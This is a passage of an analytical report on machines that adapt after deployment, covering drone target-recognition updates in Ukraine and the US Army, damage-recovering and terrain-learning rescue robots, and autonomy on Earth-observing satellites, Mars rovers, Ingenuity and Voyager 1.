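These tests show that the system can keep working when a link breaks. Neither Oracle nor Tom's Hardware reports how much better the drones recognised targets after an update, the figure a buyer would most need. At the time of the Tom's Hardware article, NATO had not ordered the system and nobody had used it in combat.

### The US Army's trials with soldiers

The US Army is also trying to adapt recognition software quickly, with more emphasis on users' feedback. ExecutiveGov reported in October 2026 that the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, had tested its aided target recognition software with an operational unit. The software is meant to help soldiers identify targets, and engineers used the soldiers' comments to adapt it for new drone missions.

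If soldiers complain that the screen shows too many alerts, engineers can quickly raise the confidence score needed for an alert. If soldiers mark which alerts were wrong, engineers can use the marks as labels to retrain the model. The Army has not published how many comments led to either kind of change, how long the changes took or whether recognition improved. It still plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, so the October report is evidence of a process for using soldiers' feedback, not of better performance.

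Some soldiers build the models themselves. CBN News' *Drones, Data, and the Soldiers Rewriting Warfare* describes a Pennsylvania National Guard team that won the innovation prize in the Army's first drone competition. One member, First Lieutenant Ryan Giallonardo, had developed a model that finds crashed drones so that soldiers can recover them. He is a software developer and data scientist in civilian life and serves one weekend a month plus two weeks a year. The team will work with the Army Research Laboratory to extend the idea. Few units can count on having a professional data scientist, and a model that depends on one part-time officer may be hard to maintain after he leaves.

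### Who does the work now

In October 2026 the US Army inducted its first ten robotics technicians, a new kind of warrant officer with the job code 390A. According to Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026), they will program, build and repair robotic systems for brigades and Special Forces groups and advise commanders on their use. Candidates take a 19-week course in which they build drones that can navigate without GPS or radio. In *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026), the Special Forces' training chief says the work demands more than drone pilots and mechanics.

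This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adaptive machines need less human labour. The Army created the job because the work had become too much for soldiers to do alongside their other duties. Chief Warrant Officer Jerry Brown said in a release quoted by Military Times that it could not be "an additional hat" for someone in a Special Forces team. Training the first ten people for the job took 190 person-weeks.

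Other soldiers are taking on technical work. *10th Special Forces Group Enhances Drone Proficiency Through Advanced Training* (Myers, 2026) describes a three-week course in which Green Berets learned to solder, assemble, program and repair drones. *How the U.S. is preparing operators for tomorrow's warfare* (Camargos Pereira, 2026) reports that Tyler Van Hook of Kognitiv Edge, which works with special operations forces, complained at a conference in May that operators now have to fly drones and set up networks but get no extra time to train.

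Some tasks have become quicker. Red Hat, a software company, claims that one operator can send updated models to an entire fleet without an outside connection. Software that picks out useful images saves people from watching hours of footage of empty fields. But while sending a file to 1,000 drones takes little more effort than sending it to ten, someone still has to recognise and label a new kind of camouflage. Scaleout gives the labelling to operators in the field instead of data scientists, and those operators also have other duties.

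An Army Research Laboratory study offers some evidence that soldiers can cope. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that 13 soldiers operated a mixed group of crewed vehicles, robots and drones in a two-week simulation, and their ratings of their own workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. The study measured the strain of operating the machines, so it provides little evidence about the labour of repairing them, labelling their images or checking a new model. Two weeks in a simulator would also leave little time for that work to build up.

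On this evidence, the work has spread from laboratories to units and the total has probably grown, but the labour per drone may have fallen. An update that takes 100 hours and goes to 5,000 drones works out at 72 seconds per drone. Armies that use thousands of drones could therefore employ many more people to maintain software while spending less time on each machine. To show a saving in labour, an army would have to count the hours worked in both laboratories and units and compare them with the number of drones that performed to standard. Peter Sarlin, whose company NestAI develops software for military drones, told Sifted that model development "starts and it never ends", so these hours would recur for as long as the fleet was in use.

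### The life of an expendable drone

RUSI estimated that Ukraine lost about 90% of the drones it used between February and July 2022. Quadcopters lasted around three flights on average and fixed-wing drones around six. Many of the attack drones that have since become common are built to fly once and explode. Task & Purpose's *The Army is planning for a new robotics technician MOS* (military occupational specialty, an Army job) quotes a general who wanted the technicians to manage "attritable consumable platforms", or machines a unit expects to lose.

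Such drones have little time to use what they learn on board. Suppose a quadcopter has a one-in-three chance of being lost on each flight, so it makes three flights on average. It has a two-in-three chance of surviving any given flight, and if it survives, it will make three more on average. What it learned on that flight will therefore help with an average of two later flights. If a ground station passes the same lesson to 1,000 new quadcopters, the lesson can help with an average of 3,000 flights.

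Engineers need data from a drone's flights before they can use them to update its model. A piloted drone sends back video until it crashes or jamming cuts the link, but an autonomous drone that keeps radio silence to avoid jamming may send nothing back, so its images are lost if it doesn't return. The lost flights are often the ones that met the newest threats. If engineers train only on footage from drones that returned, the model will learn most about conditions that drones could already survive.

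The model can remain in use after thousands of drones are lost, so its operational lifespan is how long drones using it meet the required standard. An army might require 50 successful attacks per 100 launches. If the rate falls below 50 after eight weeks, the model's lifespan in that role is eight weeks, even though no single drone lasted more than a day. Bad weather, inexperienced crews or stronger jamming could also lower the rate, so engineers would need to know why the attacks failed before they attributed the drop to the model.

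Updates can also extend the service life of drones that have never flown. A drone's AI model may be outdated after four months in a warehouse, but a technician can install a new one in minutes. This may be the clearest way that retraining prolongs the life of an expendable drone, provided that its radio, camera and computer still suit the conditions at the front.

Ukraine has an unusual source of verified results for measuring these gains. Under a government points scheme, units upload video of their strikes and earn credits for confirmed hits, which they can spend on new equipment. The videos show which attacks succeeded, but a unit has no reason to upload footage of a tank that its drone failed to detect. To count those misses, someone would have to review footage from a sample of ordinary flights.

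## Disaster-response robots that adapt to terrain and damage

Rescue teams have far fewer missions to learn from than the armies in Ukraine. Robin Murphy, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, had worked at 30 disasters by 2021 (Texas A&M University, 2021), including the World Trade Center attack in 2001, where responders used robots for the first time. *22 Drones Deployments or Assists Since 2005* (Murphy, 2022) lists 22 disasters in 17 years where her group flew drones or helped others to do so: ten hurricanes, four floods, two building collapses and one each of six other kinds, from an earthquake to a nuclear accident.

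For safety, people usually steer rescue robots by remote control. *Lessons from Robot-Assisted Disaster Response Deployments* (2022) shows an operator in a command centre with two monitors. It also cites an analysis of 114 drone calls by the Boulder Emergency Squad, a rescue team in Colorado. The analysis found that researchers' assumptions differed from what rescuers could realistically use. After part of a 12-storey building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, crews searched the rubble with robots. Murphy wrote afterwards, in *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies*, that "we're still about the same level we were 20 years ago". In a 2025 interview with UST Media, she favoured sharing the work between people and robots over full automation or full remote control.

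### Walking with a broken leg

Engineers usually prepare a robot for damage by giving it sensors to diagnose a fault and a contingency plan for each fault they foresee. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, took a different approach, which *Nature* published in 2015. Their six-legged robot doesn't diagnose anything. It looks for another way to walk:

1. Before deployment, the designers describe each gait by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. With five possible values for each of six legs, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.
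2. A simulator tries millions of gaits on an undamaged robot and keeps the fastest it finds for each combination. The resulting map contains about 13,000 gaits and their predicted speeds.
3. If the real robot slows down during a mission, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it and measures its speed with a camera.
4. It corrects its prediction for that gait and for similar ones.
5. It repeats the last two steps until a gait it has tried exceeds 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait.

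Steps 3 to 5 are a form of Bayesian optimisation, a way to find a good option with very few tests. A statistical model called a Gaussian process gives every gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty, and the robot prefers gaits that score high on either. Ignoring measurement noise, the prediction for a gait after the first trial is

new prediction = old prediction + s × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait)

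where s is the gait's similarity to the tested one, from 0 to 1. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait, but the robot has lost a leg and manages only 0.05. The prediction for a gait with a similarity of 0.8 falls by 0.20, while one with a similarity of 0.1 loses only 0.025. A single bad trial therefore rules out a whole family of gaits that rely on the missing leg.

The researchers ran 40 tests in each condition. The table gives median speeds after adaptation and the speed of a standard hand-designed gait for comparison.

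| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds to recover when one or more of its legs were shortened, unpowered or missing. The slowest runs took more than two minutes. In tests of 14 different joint faults, a robotic arm usually recovered in under 30 seconds.

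The standard gait is a weak baseline because it cannot adapt. A better comparison is the same kind of optimisation without the map, searching directly through the 36 numbers that define a gait. That search found no gait that worked, so learning in a minute seems to depend on the map.

The robot learns on board, but it can choose only from gaits that the simulator found beforehand. Engineers don't have to write a contingency plan for every fault, but they do have to build a simulator and a map for each robot design. Cully and colleagues do not compare the hours these two tasks take. The stopping rule also depends on the performance predicted for the damaged robot. A robot with two missing legs may settle on a gait of 0.17 metres per second when the mission needs 0.25, which ends its operational lifespan by the mission's standard.

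Each trial also moves the robot, which could matter a great deal on a slope of loose concrete. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) describes a method that accounts for the surroundings and lets the robot head for its targets while it recovers. The researchers tested it on a real six-legged robot in an arena. *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (2022) reports that a real six-legged robot that built its movements from layers of simpler ones recovered faster than robots using earlier methods, in tests that included a maze.

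A gait that does well in a short trial may not last. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, simulated each candidate gait for 12 seconds and trained a model to predict which ones would keep working. Each gait received a score from 0 to 1 that combined speed, straightness, energy use and stability. Over 108 simulated tasks, the chosen gaits scored 0.106 higher than those from a method inspired by Cully's, and the share of very poor results fell by 27.8 percentage points, but scores remained low when the robot had lost all or part of a leg. Averaged over the whole recovery, including the failed experiments, the method did not clearly beat a robot that kept its old gait. Twelve seconds is also a short test of endurance for a machine that may have to work for days.

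Other researchers train a single controller in advance to cope with many faults. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a controller that adapts using a long record of the robot's recent movements. When a knee locked, the robot could walk on its other three legs after two or three seconds. When researchers cut off its lower legs, a kind of damage absent from its training, it learned to walk on what was left in seven or eight seconds according to the paper's text, or tens of seconds according to a caption.

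Heavy robots have more trouble coping with damage because they cannot catch themselves with the very quick steps that small robots use. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a 68-kilogram, four-legged robot to change its stepping rate when a motor loses power. They tested the real robot on flat ground and used simulation for uneven terrain, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the robot would handle rubble. Adaptive aircraft faced a similar gap between simulated and real damage.

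### Learning where to walk

Robots often judge ground by its shape, which they measure with lasers or depth cameras. Tall grass then looks like a wall, and a closed glass door can look like an opening. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation*, let a four-legged robot called ANYmal learn from its own walking instead. A person drives it around a new place for a few minutes while it does the following:

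1. A large vision network, trained beforehand and left unchanged, turns each camera image into numerical features. Software divides the image into about 100 patches.
2. The robot compares the speed it was told to walk at with the speed it achieved, and turns the difference into a score from 0 (impassable) to 1 (easy).
3. Software works out where the robot's path appears in earlier images and gives those patches the score.
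4. A small network trains on these patches and learns to predict the score from the features.

The score is

error = ½[(difference in forward speed)² + (difference in sideways speed)²]

score = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (error − threshold)))

where k and the threshold depend on the robot. Suppose k is 20, the threshold is 0.1 and the operator asks for 1 metre per second straight ahead. If the robot reaches 0.9, the error is 0.005 and the score is 0.87. If undergrowth slows it to 0.2, the error is 0.32 and the score is about 0.01.

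The robot therefore makes its own labels from something it can measure, which a harbour camera cannot do. It has no measurements for places it hasn't walked, such as the space a tree occupies. The software assumes that these places score zero, but gives that assumption less weight the more they resemble ground the robot has crossed. It barely marks down grass that looks like the grass underfoot, but treats an unfamiliar tree trunk almost fully as an obstacle. The same rule could be dangerous in a damaged building, where a weakened floor that looks like the sound floor next to it would get a good score until the robot fell through.

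In an Oxford park, the network could barely tell ground from trees after 21 seconds of training, but it could distinguish them well after two minutes. In a wood, after a two-minute demonstration, the robot reached all eight goals, including some placed behind trees. It then followed a park footpath in three runs of 0.55, 0.5 and 1.4 kilometres. The researchers loosened its settings for the 0.5-kilometre run, and it mistook muddy patches for the path until a person turned it back. People also corrected its direction at some junctions.

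The researchers switched learning off before the footpath runs so that the robot would stick to the route it had been shown. Its longest walks therefore tested a fixed network that had trained on site for less than two minutes. They do not show how the network would behave if it kept learning for hours.

In *Wild Visual Navigation*, Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024) added more cameras and a better way of dividing images. On a seven-minute walk from a laboratory to a lawn, the system correctly marked glass doors as impassable, while the shape-based method did not. A person drove the robot throughout, so the walk tested only its perception.

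Replacing the collection and labelling of a dataset for each new site with a short drive is probably the clearest labour saving among these methods, although the researchers do not compare the hours. People still have to check the result. Frey and colleagues marked the safe ground in 209 images by hand for their offline tests.

A rescue robot would also have to move from site to site without forgetting what it had learned. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) proposes replaying a small, varied set of stored features. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026) uses a generator to recreate past data instead of storing it, much as SRI's StarCraft agent did. It updates the models selectively, based on how uncertain they are about the recreated data.

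### Judging damage from the air

Drones at recent disasters have produced 47 to 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on the scene can examine. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, trained models to label each building's damage automatically. People had already labelled the damage to 21,716 buildings in images from ten disasters. The team trained the models on six disasters and tested them on the other four: two hurricanes, a wildfire and a tornado outbreak. This closely resembles real use, because the next disaster will also be new to the model.

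The best model had a macro F1 score of 0.554, against 0.175 for random guessing. For each of five damage classes,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of buildings with that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of buildings deserving the label that get it. A class with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5 scores about 0.55. Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The model was far better than chance on new disasters, but nobody could sensibly have sent out its labels unchecked.

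The State of Florida used the system after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. It labelled 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing, and team members inspected the results before passing them to emergency managers. Manzini and colleagues call this the first operational use of such a system with small drones at federally declared disasters.

Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Research Directions* that moving the images from the field to the model took about a day each time. The 18 minutes therefore made little difference to the total time. They also report that a crew at Dekle Beach after Helene tried to save time by shrinking its images until each pixel covered 25 centimetres, much coarser than the training images. The team judged the model's labels invalid and withheld them. When the team later ran the full-size images, 82.6% of the labels changed. Building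 outlines that did not line up with the photographs changed 39.1% of labels, and people had to move the outlines by hand. The total of 415 appears to include the Dekle Beach buildings, so emergency managers probably received fewer than 415 usable results.

Both percentages compare two sets of the model's own labels without checking either against the true damage, so neither is an error rate. But the model changed its labels for four in five buildings when the images were made smaller, which clearly indicates a distribution shift. A slow internet connection caused that shift, and collecting data from more varied hurricanes would not have covered it.

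The model did not learn during either storm. Between the storms, people changed the software that delivered its results, because the one mapping specialist available during Debby was overwhelmed and other staff could not open the map files. The new version added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. This ordinary reprogramming probably helped users more than any other change between the two hurricanes.

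The same group tried a road-damage model in both responses. It covered about three square miles in five minutes on a desktop computer. According to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025), responders tolerated false alarms much better than misses. They immediately checked reports of damage and largely ignored labels that marked a road as clear. They named no single acceptable level of performance, so nobody can measure the model's operational lifespan.

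In 2025 the team trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies. Of the 21 who answered a survey, nine expected to use the system in that year's hurricane season, 11 said maybe and one said no. Manzini and colleagues do not describe any use that season, and no hurricane made landfall in the United States that year.

### Which failures learning could repair

Ground robots break down often. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, combined ten studies of robots in urban search and rescue or military use and found an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures. The causes varied widely. In one study, half the failures were in the effectors (the parts that move the robot or handle objects), while in another, 54% were in the control system.

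With more data, Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, reported 24 hours between failures and robots that were available 54% of the time. The control system caused the most failures (32%), followed by the mechanical platform. If availability is working time divided by working time plus repair time, each failure put a robot out of use for about 20 hours on average. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) also lists short radio range in cities and too little bandwidth as common problems.

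A new gait may compensate for a broken leg or a jammed joint, but it cannot charge a battery, extend a radio's range or restart the computer, without which the robot cannot learn.

These robots are more than 20 years old, and newer data come from robots that were not doing rescue work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) records 30 faults during a run with 96 robots that learned from one another's experience. Nineteen faults began in the computers or network, nine in hardware and two with a robot that was not ready, for example because it was switched off. Movement learning could have helped only with hardware faults, and some of those were in batteries and sensors, so it could have helped with at most nine of the 30 and possibly far fewer. Rubble would probably break more joints. Still, one cause of the faults was running out of computer memory, and software that learns on board needs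 additional memory.

Suppose, generously, that learning could deal with a third of all failures, and that failures occur at a constant rate. A robot that used to fail every 24 hours would now fail every 36. Its chance of finishing a 12-hour shift without a failure would rise from 61% (e^(−12/24)) to 72% (e^(−12/36)). At the worst rate in the older studies, one failure every six hours, the chance would rise from 14% to 26%. These gains would be useful, but most of the unreliability would remain.

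An average may understate how much recovery matters in a collapsed building. Crews could repair two-thirds of the failures that Carlson examined in two of the studies in the field, but only if they could reach the robot. A damaged robot that gets out of a tunnel at half speed brings back its camera and doesn't block the next robot.

### Too few disasters to test on

Rescue robots get little practice, and a mistake during a mission can cost a life. If a system works n times without a failure, its true failure rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence, be as high as

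1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, ten successful hurricane deployments show only that a system's failure rate is at most 26%, and one successful earthquake deployment shows only that it is at most 95%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 successes in a row, or about 230 years at the pace of Murphy's group. Agencies could shorten this by pooling their records, but the calculation assumes that the system stays the same, which isn't true of one that learns from every mission.

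Learning from each mission can also be slow, because a robot can measure at once whether it slipped, but the true damage to a house may not be known until someone inspects it. Even then, damage labels made from the air and on the ground can disagree, and Manzini and colleagues want to measure this disagreement before anyone relies on future versions of the system. They argue that disasters inherently produce data unlike the training data, and that human oversight is for now the only practical safeguard. They also admit that this oversight cannot continue in its present form, because researchers did the checking and may not be available next time.

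Robots can get more practice in ordinary emergencies than in disasters. The Boulder squad used drones on 114 calls in less than six years, about 20 a year. A team could let its robots learn on such calls and in exercises, then test them for forgetting before the next disaster. However, a robot would learn little about searching a collapsed car park from searching a hillside for a lost walker.

At a disaster site, a team could follow the method the Oxford and Zurich researchers used in the park. A person would drive the robot over nearby ground for two minutes, switch learning off and check which areas the network has marked as safe before sending the robot in alone. As with Scaleout's drones, the commander would then know which version is in use. But with learning off, the robot would have to stop or call for help if it met a different kind of floor further in.

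## Spacecraft and rovers on long missions

A rescue robot that meets an unfamiliar floor can stop and call for help, but a Mars rover has to wait much longer for an answer because a radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way, according to R&D World. People on Earth cannot steer the rover around a rock as it drives or replace a broken wheel. Exploration therefore seems to need machines that adapt without people more than any other field does.

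### The open-world learning proposal

Langley (2019) made this case in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit research centre. His example is an underwater vehicle that can operate near the surface along one coast and then enters a new region. There it meets conditions its designers did not foresee: strong currents that threaten to push it off course, unfamiliar kelp that fouls its propellers, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent that degrade its batteries.

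Langley defines the problem precisely. An agent's knowledge serves it well enough in a range of settings until sudden, unannounced changes make it perform worse. From limited experience, the agent has to work out when the changes happened and how to revise its knowledge. He lists four abilities it would need:

- **Performance:** it pursues its goals with the knowledge it has, for example by finding and collecting objects.
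- **Monitoring:** it compares what it observes with what it expected, and detects that it is veering to the right.
- **Diagnosis:** it generates possible causes, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and chooses between them.
- **Repair:** it revises only the knowledge at fault, for example its model of the propeller.

Diagnosis matters because a current and a faulty propeller can both push the vehicle to its right at first. The vehicle could tell them apart by turning round, since the current would then push it to its left while the propeller would still pull it to the right. Cully's six-legged robot tried other gaits without diagnosing the fault, which is quicker but gives no warning that the same fault might affect another task.

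Langley rules out using ordinary reinforcement learning alone because it needs millions of attempts. He suggests testing agents in simulators that introduce changes at random times, and measuring separately how long an agent takes to detect a change and how quickly it recovers. The evaluators of DARPA's lifelong-learning programme had wanted to measure recovery in a similar way but found their scores too noisy.

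The paper is a proposal, and Langley says researchers had studied each ability separately but had not combined them. *AI Autonomy*, which presents a rival framework, criticises the paper for lacking detail and an implemented system. Real missions have all four abilities, but people on Earth do most of the diagnosis and repair.

### A satellite that chose its own targets

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave a satellite some of these abilities more than 20 years ago. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software that had been running on the Earth Observing-1 satellite since January 2004. *Safe Agents in Space* explains how it was to watch a volcano:

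1. Scientists send the satellite a list of targets.
2. Planning software schedules regular images of them.
3. The satellite photographs Mount Etna in infrared and near-infrared light.
4. Other software looks for fresh lava in the image. If it finds none, the satellite does not send the image to Earth.
5. If it finds lava, it sets a new goal to keep watching Etna, and the planner changes the schedule to make room.

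The satellite did this with a processor that ran 4 million instructions per second and 128 megabytes of memory, according to Tech Briefs.

Researchers on the ground had trained the satellite's classifier to recognise snow, ice and water, using images that people had labelled. The satellite chose in flight what to photograph next, but its experience did not change how it recognised anything. JPL lists "onboard machine learning" among the methods, which could wrongly suggest that the satellite learned in orbit.

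*Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow* reports that Steve Chien of JPL, who led the work, said the mission's costs had fallen from $3.6 million to $1.6 million a year. He thought this 56% saving had probably persuaded NASA to extend the mission to October 2007. His figures date from little more than a year after the software came into use, and they do not separate staff from other costs. Still, they suggest that autonomy can lengthen a mission indirectly, since the software made the satellite cheaper to run but did not make its hardware last longer. EO-1 worked until 2017, when SatNews' *Far Exceeding Initial Expectations, EO-1 Is Now Set for Decommissioning* (2017) reported that it had run out of fuel.

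### Choosing rocks, routes and times on Mars

Mars rovers use similar software, called AEGIS, to choose rocks to examine. Without it, a rover at a new location has to send pictures to Earth and wait for scientists to pick a target. AEGIS finds the outlines of rocks in the rover's pictures and measures features such as size and brightness. It then ranks the rocks by how well they match a description from scientists and points an instrument at the best match.

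JPL first used AEGIS on the Opportunity rover in 2010 and put it into routine use on Curiosity in 2016. Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that AEGIS chose the kind of rock scientists most wanted 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without intelligent targeting. AEGIS does not learn from the rocks it has measured. If scientists' interests change, they send it new settings.

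Perseverance, which landed in 2021, does more of its own driving than earlier rovers. Its AutoNav software builds a map of the ground from pairs of camera images and looks for a path around rocks and steep slopes. People mark additional areas it must avoid. Energy Daily's *Autonomous systems help NASA's Perseverance do more science on Mars* (2023) reports that the rover crossed half a kilometre of boulders in about a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed.

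The share of driving that Perseverance does autonomously depends on what counts as autonomous. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026) puts it at about 90% up to October 2024, compared with 6.2% for Curiosity. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) also report over 90% in *Roving on the Edge*, for 42.3 kilometres driven up to December 2025. But their breakdown by driving mode shows that the rover chose its own way around obstacles for only 75.3% of that distance and followed a path sent from Earth for 23.4%.

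The larger figure probably includes stretches where the rover assessed the ground but kept to the path people had sent. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same engineers, states more carefully that AutoNav had been used to "evaluate" 88% of the first 17.7 kilometres. Three-quarters is the better figure for how much of the distance the rover steered itself.

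Perseverance's AutoNav makes decisions while driving but learns nothing lasting from its drives. This became clear in spring 2024, when the rover entered rockier, steeper ground and could not use AutoNav for two months. Its designers had set a maximum tilt of 16 degrees, based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. Perseverance could not revise that limit, even after three years of driving on Mars.

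Engineers on Earth did it instead. They changed command sequences, ran many simulated drives to check that higher limits were safe, and rewrote some of the software. The rover began using the new version in August 2025, about 15 months after the two months ended, although the team had changed some settings earlier. By Langley's definition, the rover supplied the performance and part of the monitoring, and people did the rest.

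Another program, the On Board Planner, has scheduled Perseverance's activities since 5 October 2023. On earlier missions, operators fixed each activity's start time in advance and allowed generous margins, so the rover often finished early and sat idle. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of Curiosity in which activities took, on average, 28% less time than operators had allowed. Perseverance's operators instead send a list of activities with priorities, permitted times and conditions, such as taking pictures only after a drive. The planner fits them in, highest priority first. If a drive ends early, it starts the next activity sooner or lets the rover sleep to save energy.

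The planner never goes back to improve an earlier choice, so it may miss the best schedule. The designers accepted this because the planner has to share a 133-megahertz processor with the rest of the rover's software. The planner's rules stay the same from day to day, so the rover doesn't learn here either.

Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that the rover's idle time fell significantly with its autonomous planner in service. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity, paper finds* (2026) reports that scientific productivity rose by more than 10%. In its first weeks, the planner let the rover travel 70 metres further than predicted in one drive, which freed a whole Martian day.

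These gains required extensive checking. Engineers tested the planner's first release against 154 requirements and resolved 57 anomalies, several of them in the way it controlled heating. Five weeks after the planner took over, when the Sun came between Mars and Earth, the team went back to the old fixed schedule for about three weeks. They used the less autonomous method when the rover was hardest to reach, though this may have been for convenience, since the rover was parked and had little to do.

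Autonomy has not removed the need for staff either. The team that controls and maintains Perseverance's wheels, arm and drill has had up to 60 engineers. In the period that Maimone and colleagues cover, 25 people left, more than half the team, and budget cuts meant the project replaced only 40% of them. Perseverance kept setting driving records, but the departures do not show that autonomy saved labour, because the engineers attribute them to layoffs, budgets and other jobs.

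### Routes drafted by a language model

In December 2025, JPL tried to reduce the work of planning Perseverance's routes. AutoNav cannot see far ahead, so human planners usually study pictures from orbit and mark waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, a vision-language model that can interpret both pictures and text, marked the waypoints for two drives. Claude ran on Earth, not on the rover.

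The engineers gave the model data and notes from years of driving. It used orbital images and slope maps to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a path. It then critiqued and revised its draft and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

People ran the plan's commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and the rover's usual drivers reviewed the route. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the drivers made minor changes. For example, ground-level pictures, which the model did not have, showed the sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

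JPL says AI produced the route "without the input of human route planners", which is hard to reconcile with the drivers' changes. The route is more accurately described as an AI draft that people corrected. Anthropic, which makes the model, says the engineers expect the method to halve planning time. A measurement of the time saved would have to include the hours people spent preparing the notes and reviewing the result.

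The two drives made up about 1% of the distance Perseverance had covered by then. The best-documented advance since then is in how the rover finds its position, which becomes less certain as it drives. In February 2026, after a 159-metre drive, Perseverance matched its own pictures to a map from orbit and corrected its estimate without waiting for Earth. JPL hopes this will allow drives of a kilometre or more on a single plan. On 11 October, Perseverance broke the record for the longest total distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026), but none of these advances required the rover to learn.

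### When the ground has no features

Perseverance and its small helicopter, Ingenuity, both estimated their movement by tracking pebbles and other details from one picture to the next. This method works on most of Mars, but both vehicles had trouble on smooth sand, where there are too few details to track.

On the rover, the method has succeeded 99.83% of the time. Of the failures up to December 2025, 34 (42%) happened on one 75-metre stretch of ground with little detail. Two drives stopped there automatically. For the next drive, the planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful estimate every 20 metres. They knew from the rover's design that it could free itself even if its wheels spun for 20 metres without moving it forward, and the ground there was firm. The failures continued for 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more detail.

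The Ingenuity helicopter could not pause in flight to wait for instructions from Earth. On 18 January 2024, it took off on its 72nd flight, a short vertical hop over a field of sand ripples. JPL and AeroVironment, which helped to build the helicopter, later concluded that about 20 seconds after take-off its navigation system could not find enough surface features to track. The resulting errors in its speed estimates probably caused it to land while moving sideways. It hit a slope hard and tilted, which broke its rotor blades, and it could not fly again.

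The helicopter was outside the conditions its navigation system was designed for, which were flat ground with plenty of texture. Run-time assurance might not have saved it, because a fallback controller would also have needed a reliable speed estimate. Learning could not have found details that were missing from the pictures. An earlier warning might have helped, if the software had compared the sand with the ground it was designed for and ruled out flying there.

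The Mars helicopter Ingenuity far outlived its plan of up to five flights in 30 days, partly because its hardware was durable and partly because engineers kept changing its software. When a sensor that measured its tilt before take-off failed in 2022, they sent a patch that used another sensor instead. Later that year they sent software that helped it avoid hazards when landing and navigate over hilly ground.

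### Repairs from Earth

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the most striking case of a mission that people have extended by reprogramming. In November 2023 it began to send meaningless data. Its radio worked, so engineers suspected the computer that packages measurements for sending. They proceeded as follows:

1. In March 2024 they sent a command that prompted the computer to try different parts of its program.
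2. The reply included a copy of the computer's memory. Engineers compared it with an earlier copy and found that about 3% was corrupt, probably because a single chip had failed.
3. They could not repair the chip, so they had to move the affected code. No free space was large enough for all of it. They divided it into sections, stored these in different places and corrected every reference from one section to another.
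4. On 18 April they sent the first part of the new code. A signal took about 22½ hours to reach the spacecraft and as long to return, so they learned two days later that it had worked.

By June, Voyager 1 was again sending usable data from all four of its working instruments. The repair took seven months and may have saved the mission. Engineers on Earth did all the monitoring, diagnosis and repair, and this work probably could not have been done on board. Voyager's computers have about 70 kilobytes of memory in total, and the fault was in one that any repair software would have needed.

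Opportunity landed in 2004 for a mission of 90 Martian days and lasted nearly 15 years. Gizmodo's *How Far Has NASA’s Perseverance Rover Traveled on Mars?* gives its total distance as 45.16 kilometres. Engineers sent it better route-planning software almost three years after landing. When part of the memory that kept data overnight began to fail in 2014, they changed its software to avoid the faulty section. For long periods they also had the rover send each day's results before it switched off. Luck also mattered, because winds repeatedly blew dust off its solar panels. In 2018 a storm blocked the sunlight, and engineers could not restore the rover's power through software.

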